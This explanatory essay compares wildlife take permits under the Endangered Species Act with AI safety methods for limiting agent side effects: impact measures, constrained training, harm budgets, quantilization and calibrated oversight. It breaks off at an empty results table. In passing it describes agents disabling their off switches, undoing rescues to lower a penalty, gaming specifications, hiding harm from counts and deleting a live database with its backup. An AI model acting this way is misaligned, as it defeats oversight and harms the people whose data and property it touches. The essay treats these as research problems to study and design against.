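Fortozo (2026), in *USFWS clarifies ESA 'take' interpretation*, reports that the seriousness of an injury doesn't affect whether it counts as take under the memo. On this reading, a turbine that kills an Indiana bat hasn't taken it, and a new wind farm next to Bitter Ridge would not need a permit. Dan Ashe, who led the Service under President Obama, objected in ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026) that people would escape responsibility even for consequences they could easily predict. The Interior Department replied that harassing, wounding and killing protected wildlife remain illegal. The wording of the statute does prohibit these acts, but the reply omits the memo's requirement that the act be aimed at the animal.

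### The arguments in court

The agencies argue from the ordinary meaning of "take", which for wild animals traditionally meant killing or capturing them. Congress defined the word in the Act with ten verbs, and nine of them, such as "hunt", "shoot" and "trap", fit that meaning well. Courts often interpret a word in a list to be similar in meaning to the others, so "harm" should also mean something a person does to a particular animal. The agencies add that other sections address habitat explicitly, by restricting federal projects and letting the government buy land. If Congress had wanted the take ban to restrict private land use, it would presumably have said so.

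Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument in his dissent in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), but the Supreme Court's majority upheld the old definition as a reasonable reading of the law. The agencies contend that the Court was only deferring to them, under a doctrine it abandoned in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. They now have to follow the law's single best meaning, which they believe is Scalia's.

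Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on September 9, joining conservation groups that had been filing cases since July. Their strongest argument is based on the permits Congress created in 1982 for take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2026) argues that these permits make sense only if the Act already prohibited unintended take, since nobody needs a permit for something legal. The states also argue that *Sweet Home* remains binding, and that the agencies failed to explain their reversal properly and skipped a required environmental review.

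Both sides have a reasonable case on habitat. *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions standing, which helps the states. But a ruling that a definition is reasonable doesn't oblige an agency to keep it forever, as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor said in her separate opinion in *Sweet Home*.

The permit argument is harder for the agencies to answer, especially when they defend the memo. Their July notice still counts it as incidental take when a fishing crew inevitably nets an endangered fish. The crew doesn't aim for that fish any more than a ship's captain aims for a whale. If neither is taking an animal, it's hard to see what the 1982 permits are for.

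The Justice Department asked for judgment without a trial in four of the cases on October 7, almost three months after the first challengers sued in California. Fortozo (2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*) reports that these four cases, in California and South Carolina, were the first to get this far, and that the department asked for quick decisions. No ruling on the motions had appeared by early December 2026.

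### What still applies, and why permits need a ban

The Marine Mammal Protection Act is a separate law with its own definition of take, and neither the July rule nor the memo changes it. It still requires authorization for incidental harassment, even under the Gulf exemption, so the Columbia survey would need authorization today. In October, a month after Nesvik's memo, his agency issued the rule that covers accidental harm to polar bears in Alaska. The eagle law remains in force, as do state laws such as California's endangered species act. Outside the Gulf exemption, federal agencies must still make sure their projects are not likely to jeopardize a listed species.

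The Endangered Species Act's text hasn't changed, and citizens can still sue as they did at Beech Ridge. A judge in such a case doesn't have to accept Nesvik's interpretation, because the 2024 decision the agencies rely on requires courts to interpret laws for themselves. A future administration could also withdraw the memo. A company planning to run a wind farm for 30 years may therefore decide that a permit is still worth having.

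The reasons for getting a permit have become much weaker, though. A wind company accepts the costs of a permit in return for protection from a penalty, so it gains nothing if nobody will impose the penalty. ESI ran wind farms for years without permits and agreed to apply for them only when it pleaded guilty. Beech Ridge's owners knew about the bats before they started building but applied only after a judge restricted their turbines.

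There would also be less monitoring, because the requirement to monitor usually comes from the permit. Without the Bitter Ridge permit, probably no one would have learned how far off the company's forecast was. Similarly, a company deploying AI agents would have little reason to accept a harm budget, and the inspections that go with it, if it could cause the same harm without one and face no added consequences.

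Regulators also need to be able to act against companies that do have permits. On December 1 the House passed a permitting bill by 249 votes to 176, and a White House official expected President Trump to sign it two days later. *BAAJA permitting bill heads to Trump without Radewagen’s seabed mining amendment* (Velez Gonzalez, 2026) reports that section 1401 protects approved projects from having their federal permits revoked or changed. House leaders allowed no votes on amendments, including one that would have exempted the enforcement of environmental standards. It's unclear how far the section would protect a project that had exceeded a take limit. If it protected such a project fully, an agency could still set a take limit in a permit but would lose its most direct way of enforcing it.

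## How does alignment research limit side effects, and how does that differ from a take limit?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, years before language-model agents began deleting people's records. Later researchers developed several ways to measure impact, but most used them to penalize impact rather than cap it.

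The paper's example is a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in its path. Designers train such a robot by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. The reward is a score that the designers define with a formula. If the formula covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase whenever that saves time. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need penalties for damaged walls, shorted sockets and any other harm the robot could do in the room.

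Amodei and colleagues thought a general penalty on change might work instead. People have usually arranged their surroundings the way they like them, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. The same penalty might work for many tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives cleaning, driving and financial transactions as examples, but adds that impact is hard to quantify even for one fixed task.

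A robot penalized for how far a room is from its starting state would resist every change, including those that people make. Its designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stayed still. That works better, although a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing an agent's influence over its surroundings, measured in bits of information. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives only one bit of control (press it or don't), so the penalty for controlling it would be tiny.

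### Counting the options an agent destroys

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by what an agent makes impossible. They describe the world as a set of states, where a state records where everything is. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is:

R(x; y) = the largest achievable average of γ^N

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the best possible chance of ever getting there. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states:

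d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

In this formula, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β is a weight the designers choose.

Suppose a room has two rows of four squares. A box is in the top row, second from the left, and the agent is just to its right. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the box's square and loses 1 point per move. It can get there in one move by pushing the box left into the corner, or in five by walking around through the bottom row and pushing the box right.

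The box can't leave the top row, because the agent would have to stand outside the room to push it down. That leaves four places for the box and seven for the agent, or 28 states. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can never get behind it to push it out, so only 7 states remain. If the agent pushes it right, it can still push it back later, and all 28 remain. With γ = 1 and β = 6, the two routes compare as follows:

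| Route | Task reward | States still reachable | Penalty d | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push left into the corner | 9 | 7 of 28 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Walk around and push right | 5 | 28 of 28 | 0 | 5 |

Without the penalty, the agent would push the box into the corner. With any β above about 5.3, the longer route scores higher, even though nobody specified that corners are bad.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test in which the agent couldn't restore the starting state whichever way it pushed the box. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, was at its maximum for both pushes, so the agent took the shortcut. That penalty would also have been the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer route, because pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable.

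### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect under extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then:

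Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

R is the task reward, and λ weights the penalty, as β does. In the box room, suppose there are four extra goals, one for each place the box could be, and each is worth 1 as long as the agent can still achieve it (ignoring delays). Pushing the box into the corner makes three of them impossible. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 4, so the agent loses 0.75λ.

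Surprisingly, the extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues generated 30 random goals for their main tests and found that as few as five were enough. A harmful action tends to rule out so many goals that even a small random sample will usually include some of them.

This penalty also applies when an action makes other goals easier to achieve. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty that covered only losses would not apply to that gain.

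### Why the baseline matters so much

Krakovna and colleagues also built a simulated sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway.

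That baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

Turner and colleagues avoided this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent pays for moving the vase once and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. They tested seven agents on five small grids, including these three:

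| Undesired behavior | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

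Relative reachability did worse here because this version used the no-agent baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their own design choices, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a stepwise baseline in a later version of their paper. So the results are mainly evidence about which baseline to use and whether to penalize gains. They don't show that counting goals is better than counting states.

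The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing afterward, so the breakage counts as the normal course of events. Researchers handle this by simulating what would follow each action if the agent then did nothing.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can fail too. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

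Their alternative rewards an agent for remaining able to do whatever task comes next. In a world without randomness, the extra reward is proportional to:

Σ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

F(i) is the chance that the next task is i, nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need for it, and nᵢ′ is the number it would need if it had done nothing from the start. The agent earns the full amount if it can do every future task at least as quickly as an idle agent could. It gains nothing by becoming faster than that, so it has no reason to take the customer's sushi. In such worlds, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

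In a puzzle with two boxes, an ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode and the new agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a small neural network to approximate it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an ordinary agent. Because the method compares outcomes with a world where the agent never acted, it could reintroduce offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing this by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact, instead of only for the rescue.

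### From toy rooms to SafeLife

These grids are all small, and an impact measure that works on them might fail on larger ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test and concluded that both measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

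Half a year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, where there are billions of states. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from images of random exploration. The table compares the result with the same training algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
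|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The higher rewards are odd, because a penalty normally reduces the reward an agent earns. Turner and colleagues suspect that their penalty happened to help the agent learn.

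These results are good evidence that impact measures can work outside toy rooms, but SafeLife is still far from an office network. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Using four or eight extra goals worked worse than using one, and the researchers could not explain why. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

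### Raising the permitted impact step by step

Turner had earlier proposed something much closer to a real budget. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 forum post under the name TurnTrout, the unit of impact is a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. The agent's score for a plan is:

Score = u − (total penalty of the plan) ÷ (N × the penalty for one paperclip)

Here u measures success at the task and is always between 0 and 1. A plan with more impact than N paperclips therefore loses more than 1 point and scores below zero, while doing nothing scores at least zero. This makes N a cap on impact. The operator starts with a small N, for which the agent does little or nothing, and raises it until the agent does something useful.

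In a first version, an agent could plan to press a risky button a few times, fail, and then make a new plan as if the earlier presses carried no penalty. Turner closed this loophole by carrying past penalties forward until the end of a long fixed period, when the total resets. A take limit also has a running total and a fixed term.

The procedure resembles what the developers of Sweet Acres did when they applied for a short first permit with intensive monitoring. It also depends on good monitoring, because an operator who raises N until the agent becomes useful will notice the useful work but may miss a side effect that appears at the same setting.

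*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes another problem, which can arise when lowering λ in small steps. One step might leave the agent idle and the next might make it unsafe, with no useful setting tried in between. Smaller steps would help, but nobody knows in advance how small they need to be.

### How a take limit differs

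Take limits and impact measures both restrict unintended harm from a permitted activity, but they differ in at least four ways:

| | Impact measure | Take limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | General change, such as lost options | Counted harm to named species |
| Baseline | What would have happened if the agent had done nothing | The species' present condition, including earlier harm from others |
| Offsetting | Often a failure | Often a duty |
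| Form of the limit | Usually a price for each unit of change | A total for a stated period |

A take limit and an impact measure use different units. Bitter Ridge's permit counts dead Indiana bats and northern long-eared bats. Relative reachability would also count bent grass and moved gravel, in proportion to how many states they put out of reach. This makes an impact measure useful against harms that nobody predicted, but its results are hard to interpret. A regulator can consider whether 69 dead bats are too many, but would struggle to know where to start with a reachability loss of 0.04.

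Some recent work on language-model agents has moved toward naming specific harms. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, labeled each tool in a simulated office by its effect. Deleting an event and sending an email, for example, are "destructive" because the agent can't undo them. A program then counted the destructive actions that the user hadn't confirmed, and found 94 for one small model on one set of tasks. A permit could use this kind of count directly.

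An impact measure penalizes an agent for the difference between what happened and a baseline. A take count doesn't subtract a baseline, so a bat that hits a turbine counts as one death even if it would have starved that winter anyway. The legal environmental baseline is instead used to show an agency how much harm a species has already suffered.

Suppose 40 agents, one after another, each delete 2 percent of the files remaining in a shared archive. With a stepwise baseline, each agent compares its deletions with the archive it found, so each receives about the same small penalty. By the end, 55 percent of the files are gone. An official with an up-to-date environmental baseline would see the archive shrinking and could refuse permission to the thirtieth agent.

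Lindner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of offsetting, in which an agent undoes effects it has caused. An agent should be free to undo things it did on the way to its goal, like opening a door, but shouldn't undo the results of the task itself, like rescuing a vase. For example, an agent whose job is to close a fraudulent account shouldn't collect its reward and then reopen the account to bring the world back to the baseline. Existing baselines either allow both kinds of offsetting or discourage both.

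Permit holders, by contrast, usually have to compensate for their harm. The contractor for Bitter Ridge secured about 100 acres of bat habitat, but this doesn't reduce the number of deaths counted against the take limit. Compensation is a separate duty, so it doesn't entitle a permit holder to more take. A harm budget for agents could work the same way. An agent would be right to restore a deleted record from a backup, but the deletion would still count against its budget.

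**The form of the limit.** A penalty weight works like a tax on pollution, while a take limit works like a cap. In the box room, β = 6 was enough to make the agent walk around. Suppose the task becomes urgent and each move loses the agent 2 points instead of 1. Walking around now scores 0 and the corner route scores 3.5, so the agent jams the box in the corner. If 200 out of 1,000 rooms are urgent, it will jam 200 boxes, because the formula has no cap that would stop it at 100.

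Lindner and colleagues note that, in theory, a penalty weight can produce the same behavior as a fixed constraint if the designers choose the right value. But the right value depends on the tasks, which change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) therefore adjusts the weight, λ, during use, raising it after each bad outcome so that the long-run rate of such outcomes stays near a chosen target.

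One advantage of a penalty over a cap is that it discourages every unit of harm. An agent with a budget of 100 jammed boxes has no reason to avoid jamming the first 99. Take permits correct for this by also requiring the holder to minimize harm as far as practicable. A harm budget would need a similar rule, or the agent might treat any harm within the budget as acceptable.

### Objections to impact measures

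Doing nothing can be dangerous when, for example, an AI system is driving a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues describe a strange consequence in the later version of their relative reachability paper. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline always contains a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. They reply in their 2020 paper that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't blamed for outcomes it didn't cause. This seems right for an agent that is a bystander, but it doesn't help when the agent is already driving. Designers could use a safe default policy, such as following the road, but they would have to write one for each kind of task.

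A counted limit mostly avoids the problem, since a crash counts regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Someone still has to decide who caused the crash. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's files and some are lost, the operator would have to decide whether stopping counts as causing the loss.

**Impact measures can penalize harmless or helpful changes.** Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system might choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. It would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. Designers can weight kinds of change differently, but then they must specify what people value, which impact measures were meant to avoid.

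Take limits avoid this by naming the harm, but nobody can list everything an agent might break, which is the problem Amodei and colleagues started with. Wildlife law handles omissions with a default ban. Under its authorization, the Columbia survey could not take any marine mammal that was not on its list, because the underlying ban covers them all. A harm budget for agents would need a similar default, so that unlisted harms are forbidden. Someone would still have to define what the ban covers, as the dispute over the word "harm" shows.

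A robot that crosses a street disturbs the air, which may eventually change the weather. The better an agent is at predicting such effects, the larger its penalty for any action. If the penalty's weight, λ, is high, the agent does nothing. If λ is low, the agent may cause real damage that the measure can't distinguish from a change in the weather. Lindner and colleagues favor comparing probabilities instead of exact outcomes, an idea from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The chance of rain next month is about the same whether or not the robot crosses the street. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021. A take limit doesn't have this problem because it counts only specified harms.

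**Nobody knows how to set the weight, λ.** Its useful range may be very narrow, and a value that works for one task can fail on another. A take limit can also be wrong, as it was at Bitter Ridge, but that limit was a count of dead bats, so search teams could discover the mistake within a few years. If λ is wrong, people may not find out until the agent has done damage.

**An agent may exploit the measure.** The agent that puts the vase back on the belt does so because that lowers its penalty. A counted limit has the same problem, and may make it worse. Unlike a turbine, an agent trained to stay under a count could learn to cause harm where nobody counts it, or to split its work so that the harm appears in another agent's total. Impact measures at least don't depend on someone finding the harm afterward, because the penalty is calculated from the agent's own predictions. But those predictions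 can be wrong, and an operator who relies on them has no independent check.

**Low impact may not be what people need.** According to a comment in TurnTrout's *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, impact measures matter most in an unlikely situation, where people could build an AI that would rapidly transform the world, have all decided not to, and mainly worry about doing it by accident. This is a fair criticism of impact measures as a defense against catastrophe, but it is much weaker when they are used to keep an office agent from breaking things.

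Take limits are for the ordinary kind of harm, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. But they work only if the harm comes in small units that a population or a business can absorb one at a time. The agent that erased PocketOS's live database and its backup might have used just one unit of a budget that counted deletions. An impact measure could have penalized that action far more than deleting a spare file.

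## Can an agent be designed to stay within a harm budget?

Designers can build a limit on harm into an agent's training. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state by taking actions and collects rewards along the way. The constrained version adds a second score, the cost, which measures harm. The agent then looks for the policy (its rule for choosing actions) that solves this problem:

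maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs, and d is the budget. An action's cost corresponds to the charge in a harm budget.

### Limiting the average

The standard way to enforce the limit is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets a price on cost. The agent chooses its policy to make the following score as high as possible, while λ, which can't go below zero, moves to make it as low as possible:

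E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

If the average cost is above d, raising λ lowers the score, so λ keeps rising until the agent changes its behavior. If the average cost is below d, λ falls toward zero.

In the room with the box, jamming the box in the corner gains the agent 8 points when the task is urgent and 4 when it isn't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rooms are urgent and the limit is an average of 0.1 jammed boxes per room, or 100 in total. If λ, the penalty per jammed box, is 6, the agent jams all 200 urgent boxes, which is twice the limit, so λ rises. If λ is above 8, the agent jams none, so λ falls. λ settles around 8, where the two routes are equally good and the agent can meet the limit by jamming half of the urgent boxes at random.

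*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to train robot-control models in a learned simulation, using a multiplier like this instead of a fixed penalty. The multiplier rises whenever the average cost of a batch of simulated runs exceeds d.

Constrained training works on fairly complicated tasks. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) used a related method to train neural networks with thousands of parameters to control simulated bodies, and the networks approximately satisfied their constraints. For language models, a 2023 method called Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score within a budget, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains.

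But the adjustment usually stops when training ends. If 400 of the next 1,000 rooms are urgent, the trained agent will still jam half of them, for a total of 200 instead of 100.

A limit on average harm can also allow very bad runs. Suppose an office agent is allowed to lose an average of 10 records per job. It would meet that limit exactly if it lost no records in nine jobs out of ten and 100 in the tenth.

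Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a simulation in *Sauté RL*. They trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a task where staying safe made it harder to perform well and only the starting position was random. Agents trained with two standard methods, one of them Achiam's, met the limit on average. But they had learned to favor performance from some starting positions and safety from others, so how much of the budget they used varied a lot between runs, and some runs went well over it.

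### Showing the agent what is left

Sootla and colleagues' own method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), makes the remaining budget part of what the agent observes. The agent starts with z = d, and the cost of each action comes off:

z(t + 1) = z(t) − cost(t)

While z is zero or more, the agent earns its normal reward. Once z falls below zero, it instead receives a large penalty, n, at every remaining step. (This leaves out discounting of later costs, as the experiments did.)

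An agent that knows how much of its harm budget remains can take a risk when most of it is left and be careful when little is left, even if the two situations are otherwise identical.

Sootla and colleagues proved that, with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, the best policy stays within it with probability 1, provided that some policy can. Training requires a finite penalty, n, but they also showed that the solution's value approaches that of the infinite-penalty solution as n grows.

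"Sauté RL" adds its method to three common training algorithms and tests the resulting agents on swinging a pendulum upright, with 100 test runs for each of five trained versions. All the Sauté runs stayed within budget, while the methods that limit only average harm had runs that exceeded it. In a harder test, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazardous area, a few Sauté runs went over budget. The average-based methods did better at the task but regularly exceeded the budget.

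On the double pendulum, a penalty of n = 200 worked well, but values of 10,000 and above led to more runs over budget, probably because such large penalties made training unstable. So "probability 1" describes the ideal problem, and an operator would still need to test how often a trained agent goes over budget.

The budget can change after training. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 when tested. A regulator could therefore tighten a limit without making the operator retrain the agent.

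Once z is below zero, the formula gives the agent the same penalty whatever it does, so the agent has no reason to prefer a little more harm to a lot more. A Sauté agent would need an outside rule, like the Columbia survey's shutdown rule, that ends the run when the budget is used up.

The agent may also exceed its budget many times while it learns. These violations are harmless in a simulated room but harmful if the agent is training on a customer's database. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the starting budget during training can reduce them.

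Several recent methods build on the idea of a visible budget. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies it to language models as they generate text, without retraining the main model. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses recorded data to work out in advance whether a given budget is enough to finish safely from a given state. The agent then rules out any action that would leave too little. For example, with 3 units left, it would skip an action that uses up only 1 if every way of finishing from there would use up at least 3 more.

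*SeqRoute* (2026) uses the same technique to control spending. For each message in a conversation, the system tracks how much money is left and chooses between a small language model and a large one that costs ten times as much per token. Spending is easier to limit than harm because the system can calculate each charge exactly. An agent that deletes the wrong record receives no such figure for the harm, so to limit harm, all of these methods depend on someone writing a cost function that detects it.

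### Staying close to a trusted policy

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization as a way to limit harm without having to define it. The designer starts with a policy people already trust, such as the range of actions a human employee might take. The agent ranks those actions by how useful it expects them to be, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would take each one.

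Let D(a) be the chance that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action can therefore become at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Now let h(a) be the harm from action a, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

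Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the trusted policy's. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent that picks from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the trusted policy's expected harm, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times.

Suppose an employee tidying a database uses a method that destroys 500 records once in a thousand jobs, and harmless methods otherwise. The employee's expected harm is 0.5 records per job. If the destructive method scores highest because it looks efficient, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will use it every time and lose 500 records per job. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will use it on average at most once in 100 jobs, for an expected harm of at most 5 records per job.

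This suggests a way to choose q from a harm budget. If employees lose 2 records per thousand jobs and the operator can accept an average of 20, then q = 0.1 is enough. The operator has to know the employees' loss rate, but the agent doesn't have to recognize harm.

The bound gets much weaker when harm comes from combinations of actions. Deleting either a file or its backup does little damage, but deleting both loses the data. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes the two choices separately, each deletion can become 10 times as likely, so doing both can become 100 times as likely. With three choices the factor is 1,000. If the harms simply add up across jobs, the factor of 10 still holds for the total.

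A suitable trusted policy may also be hard to find. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe, but then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Records of employees' work seem like a reasonable source for office tasks, but they would be less useful for tasks that no employee has done or that an agent does very differently.

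*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the agent's stated goal differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, an agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the stated goal. But an agent that simply imitated human demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. An operator who mainly wants low harm might therefore prefer plain imitation and accept an agent that is no better than its examples.

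*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting optimization in this way would significantly reduce performance, because the limit restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where there is no danger. It does not expect the method to be worthwhile. This objection is strongest for a small team of highly capable agents doing research and weaker for routine office work, where a good employee's normal methods are often good enough.

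A newer method uses data to set how far an agent may depart from the trusted policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy and a new one that performs better but may be riskier. The method caps how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, and this cap plays much the same role as 1/q. To choose the cap, it reweights the safe policy's past actions. If an action that caused harm is four times as likely under the capped policy, it counts four times. The cap starts tight and is loosened until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next, unseen action, would exceed the user's tolerance.

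Prinster and colleagues tested this in simulated protein design, where the "harm" was proposing a sequence that couldn't work. The share of unusable proposals soon rose above 80 percent without the cap, but the cap kept the risk under control. Fairly loose caps (tolerances above 60 percent) also slightly improved the designs, because the agent wasted fewer attempts. Such tolerances would be far too high for an agent that deletes records.

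The operator can set the cap before the new policy has harmed anyone, which is a big advantage. But capping the risk of rare harms takes a lot of data. Even if none of the safe policy's past actions caused harm, the operator must still allow for a risk of at least about 1 divided by the number of past actions when the agent takes its next one. Showing that the risk is below 2 percent therefore takes about 50 past actions, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about a million. The guarantee covers the average over many tasks rather than any particular action, and it can fail if the tasks change.

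### Adjusting caution after each harm

Calibrated Collective Oversight, the method by Overman and Bayati that adjusts its penalty weight during use, doesn't need the tasks to stay the same. At each step, an agent considers several possible actions and gives each a usefulness score, U. A group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, also score each action. One of the actions is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. If oᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is the baseline action, the penalty is:

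Δ(a) = Σ |oᵢ(a) − oᵢ(a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ × Δ(a). This rule is attainable utility preservation with the overseers' scores in place of the extra goals. The overseers can disagree about what the agent should do, as long as their scores for a harmful action differ from their scores for the baseline.

After each action, someone or something reports a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1. If α is the target for the average loss and η is a step size, the weight changes as follows:

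λ(t + 1) = λ(t) + η × (loss − α)

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel out the effect of one harmful action, which matches the target of one harmful action in ten. The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which tested it in simulations of robot navigation, manufacturing and stock trading.

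The bound on average loss follows from adding up the changes in λ. After T actions:

λ(T) = λ(0) + η × (total loss − αT)

Dividing by ηT and rearranging gives:

average loss = α + (λ(T) − λ(0)) ÷ (ηT)

The average can stay above α only if λ keeps growing, and it can't grow forever. Above some value, which we can call L, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always picks the baseline. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline causes no loss, so λ then starts to fall. It can overshoot L by at most one step, η, so as long as λ starts no higher than that:

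average loss ≤ α + ((L − λ(0)) ÷ η + 1) ÷ T

The last term shrinks toward zero as T grows. Multiplying the bound by T converts it into a limit on total harm. If λ starts at 0, L is 1 and η is 0.1, the total loss after any number of actions T is at most αT + 11, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

Those 11 extra harms can all come at the start. Overman and Bayati give an example in which the agent takes the harmful action every time until λ is high enough to stop it. A larger η would shorten this period but make the agent overreact to each harm later.

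The basic rule can also push λ below zero after a long run of harmless actions, and the agent would then gain from actions that the overseers flag. In their coding test, Overman and Bayati prevented this by keeping λ from going below zero, which leaves the upper bound intact.

### Results in text adventures

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions for usefulness. Five overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations. Each result is an average of ten runs of 100 steps:

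| Game | Target | Realized rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
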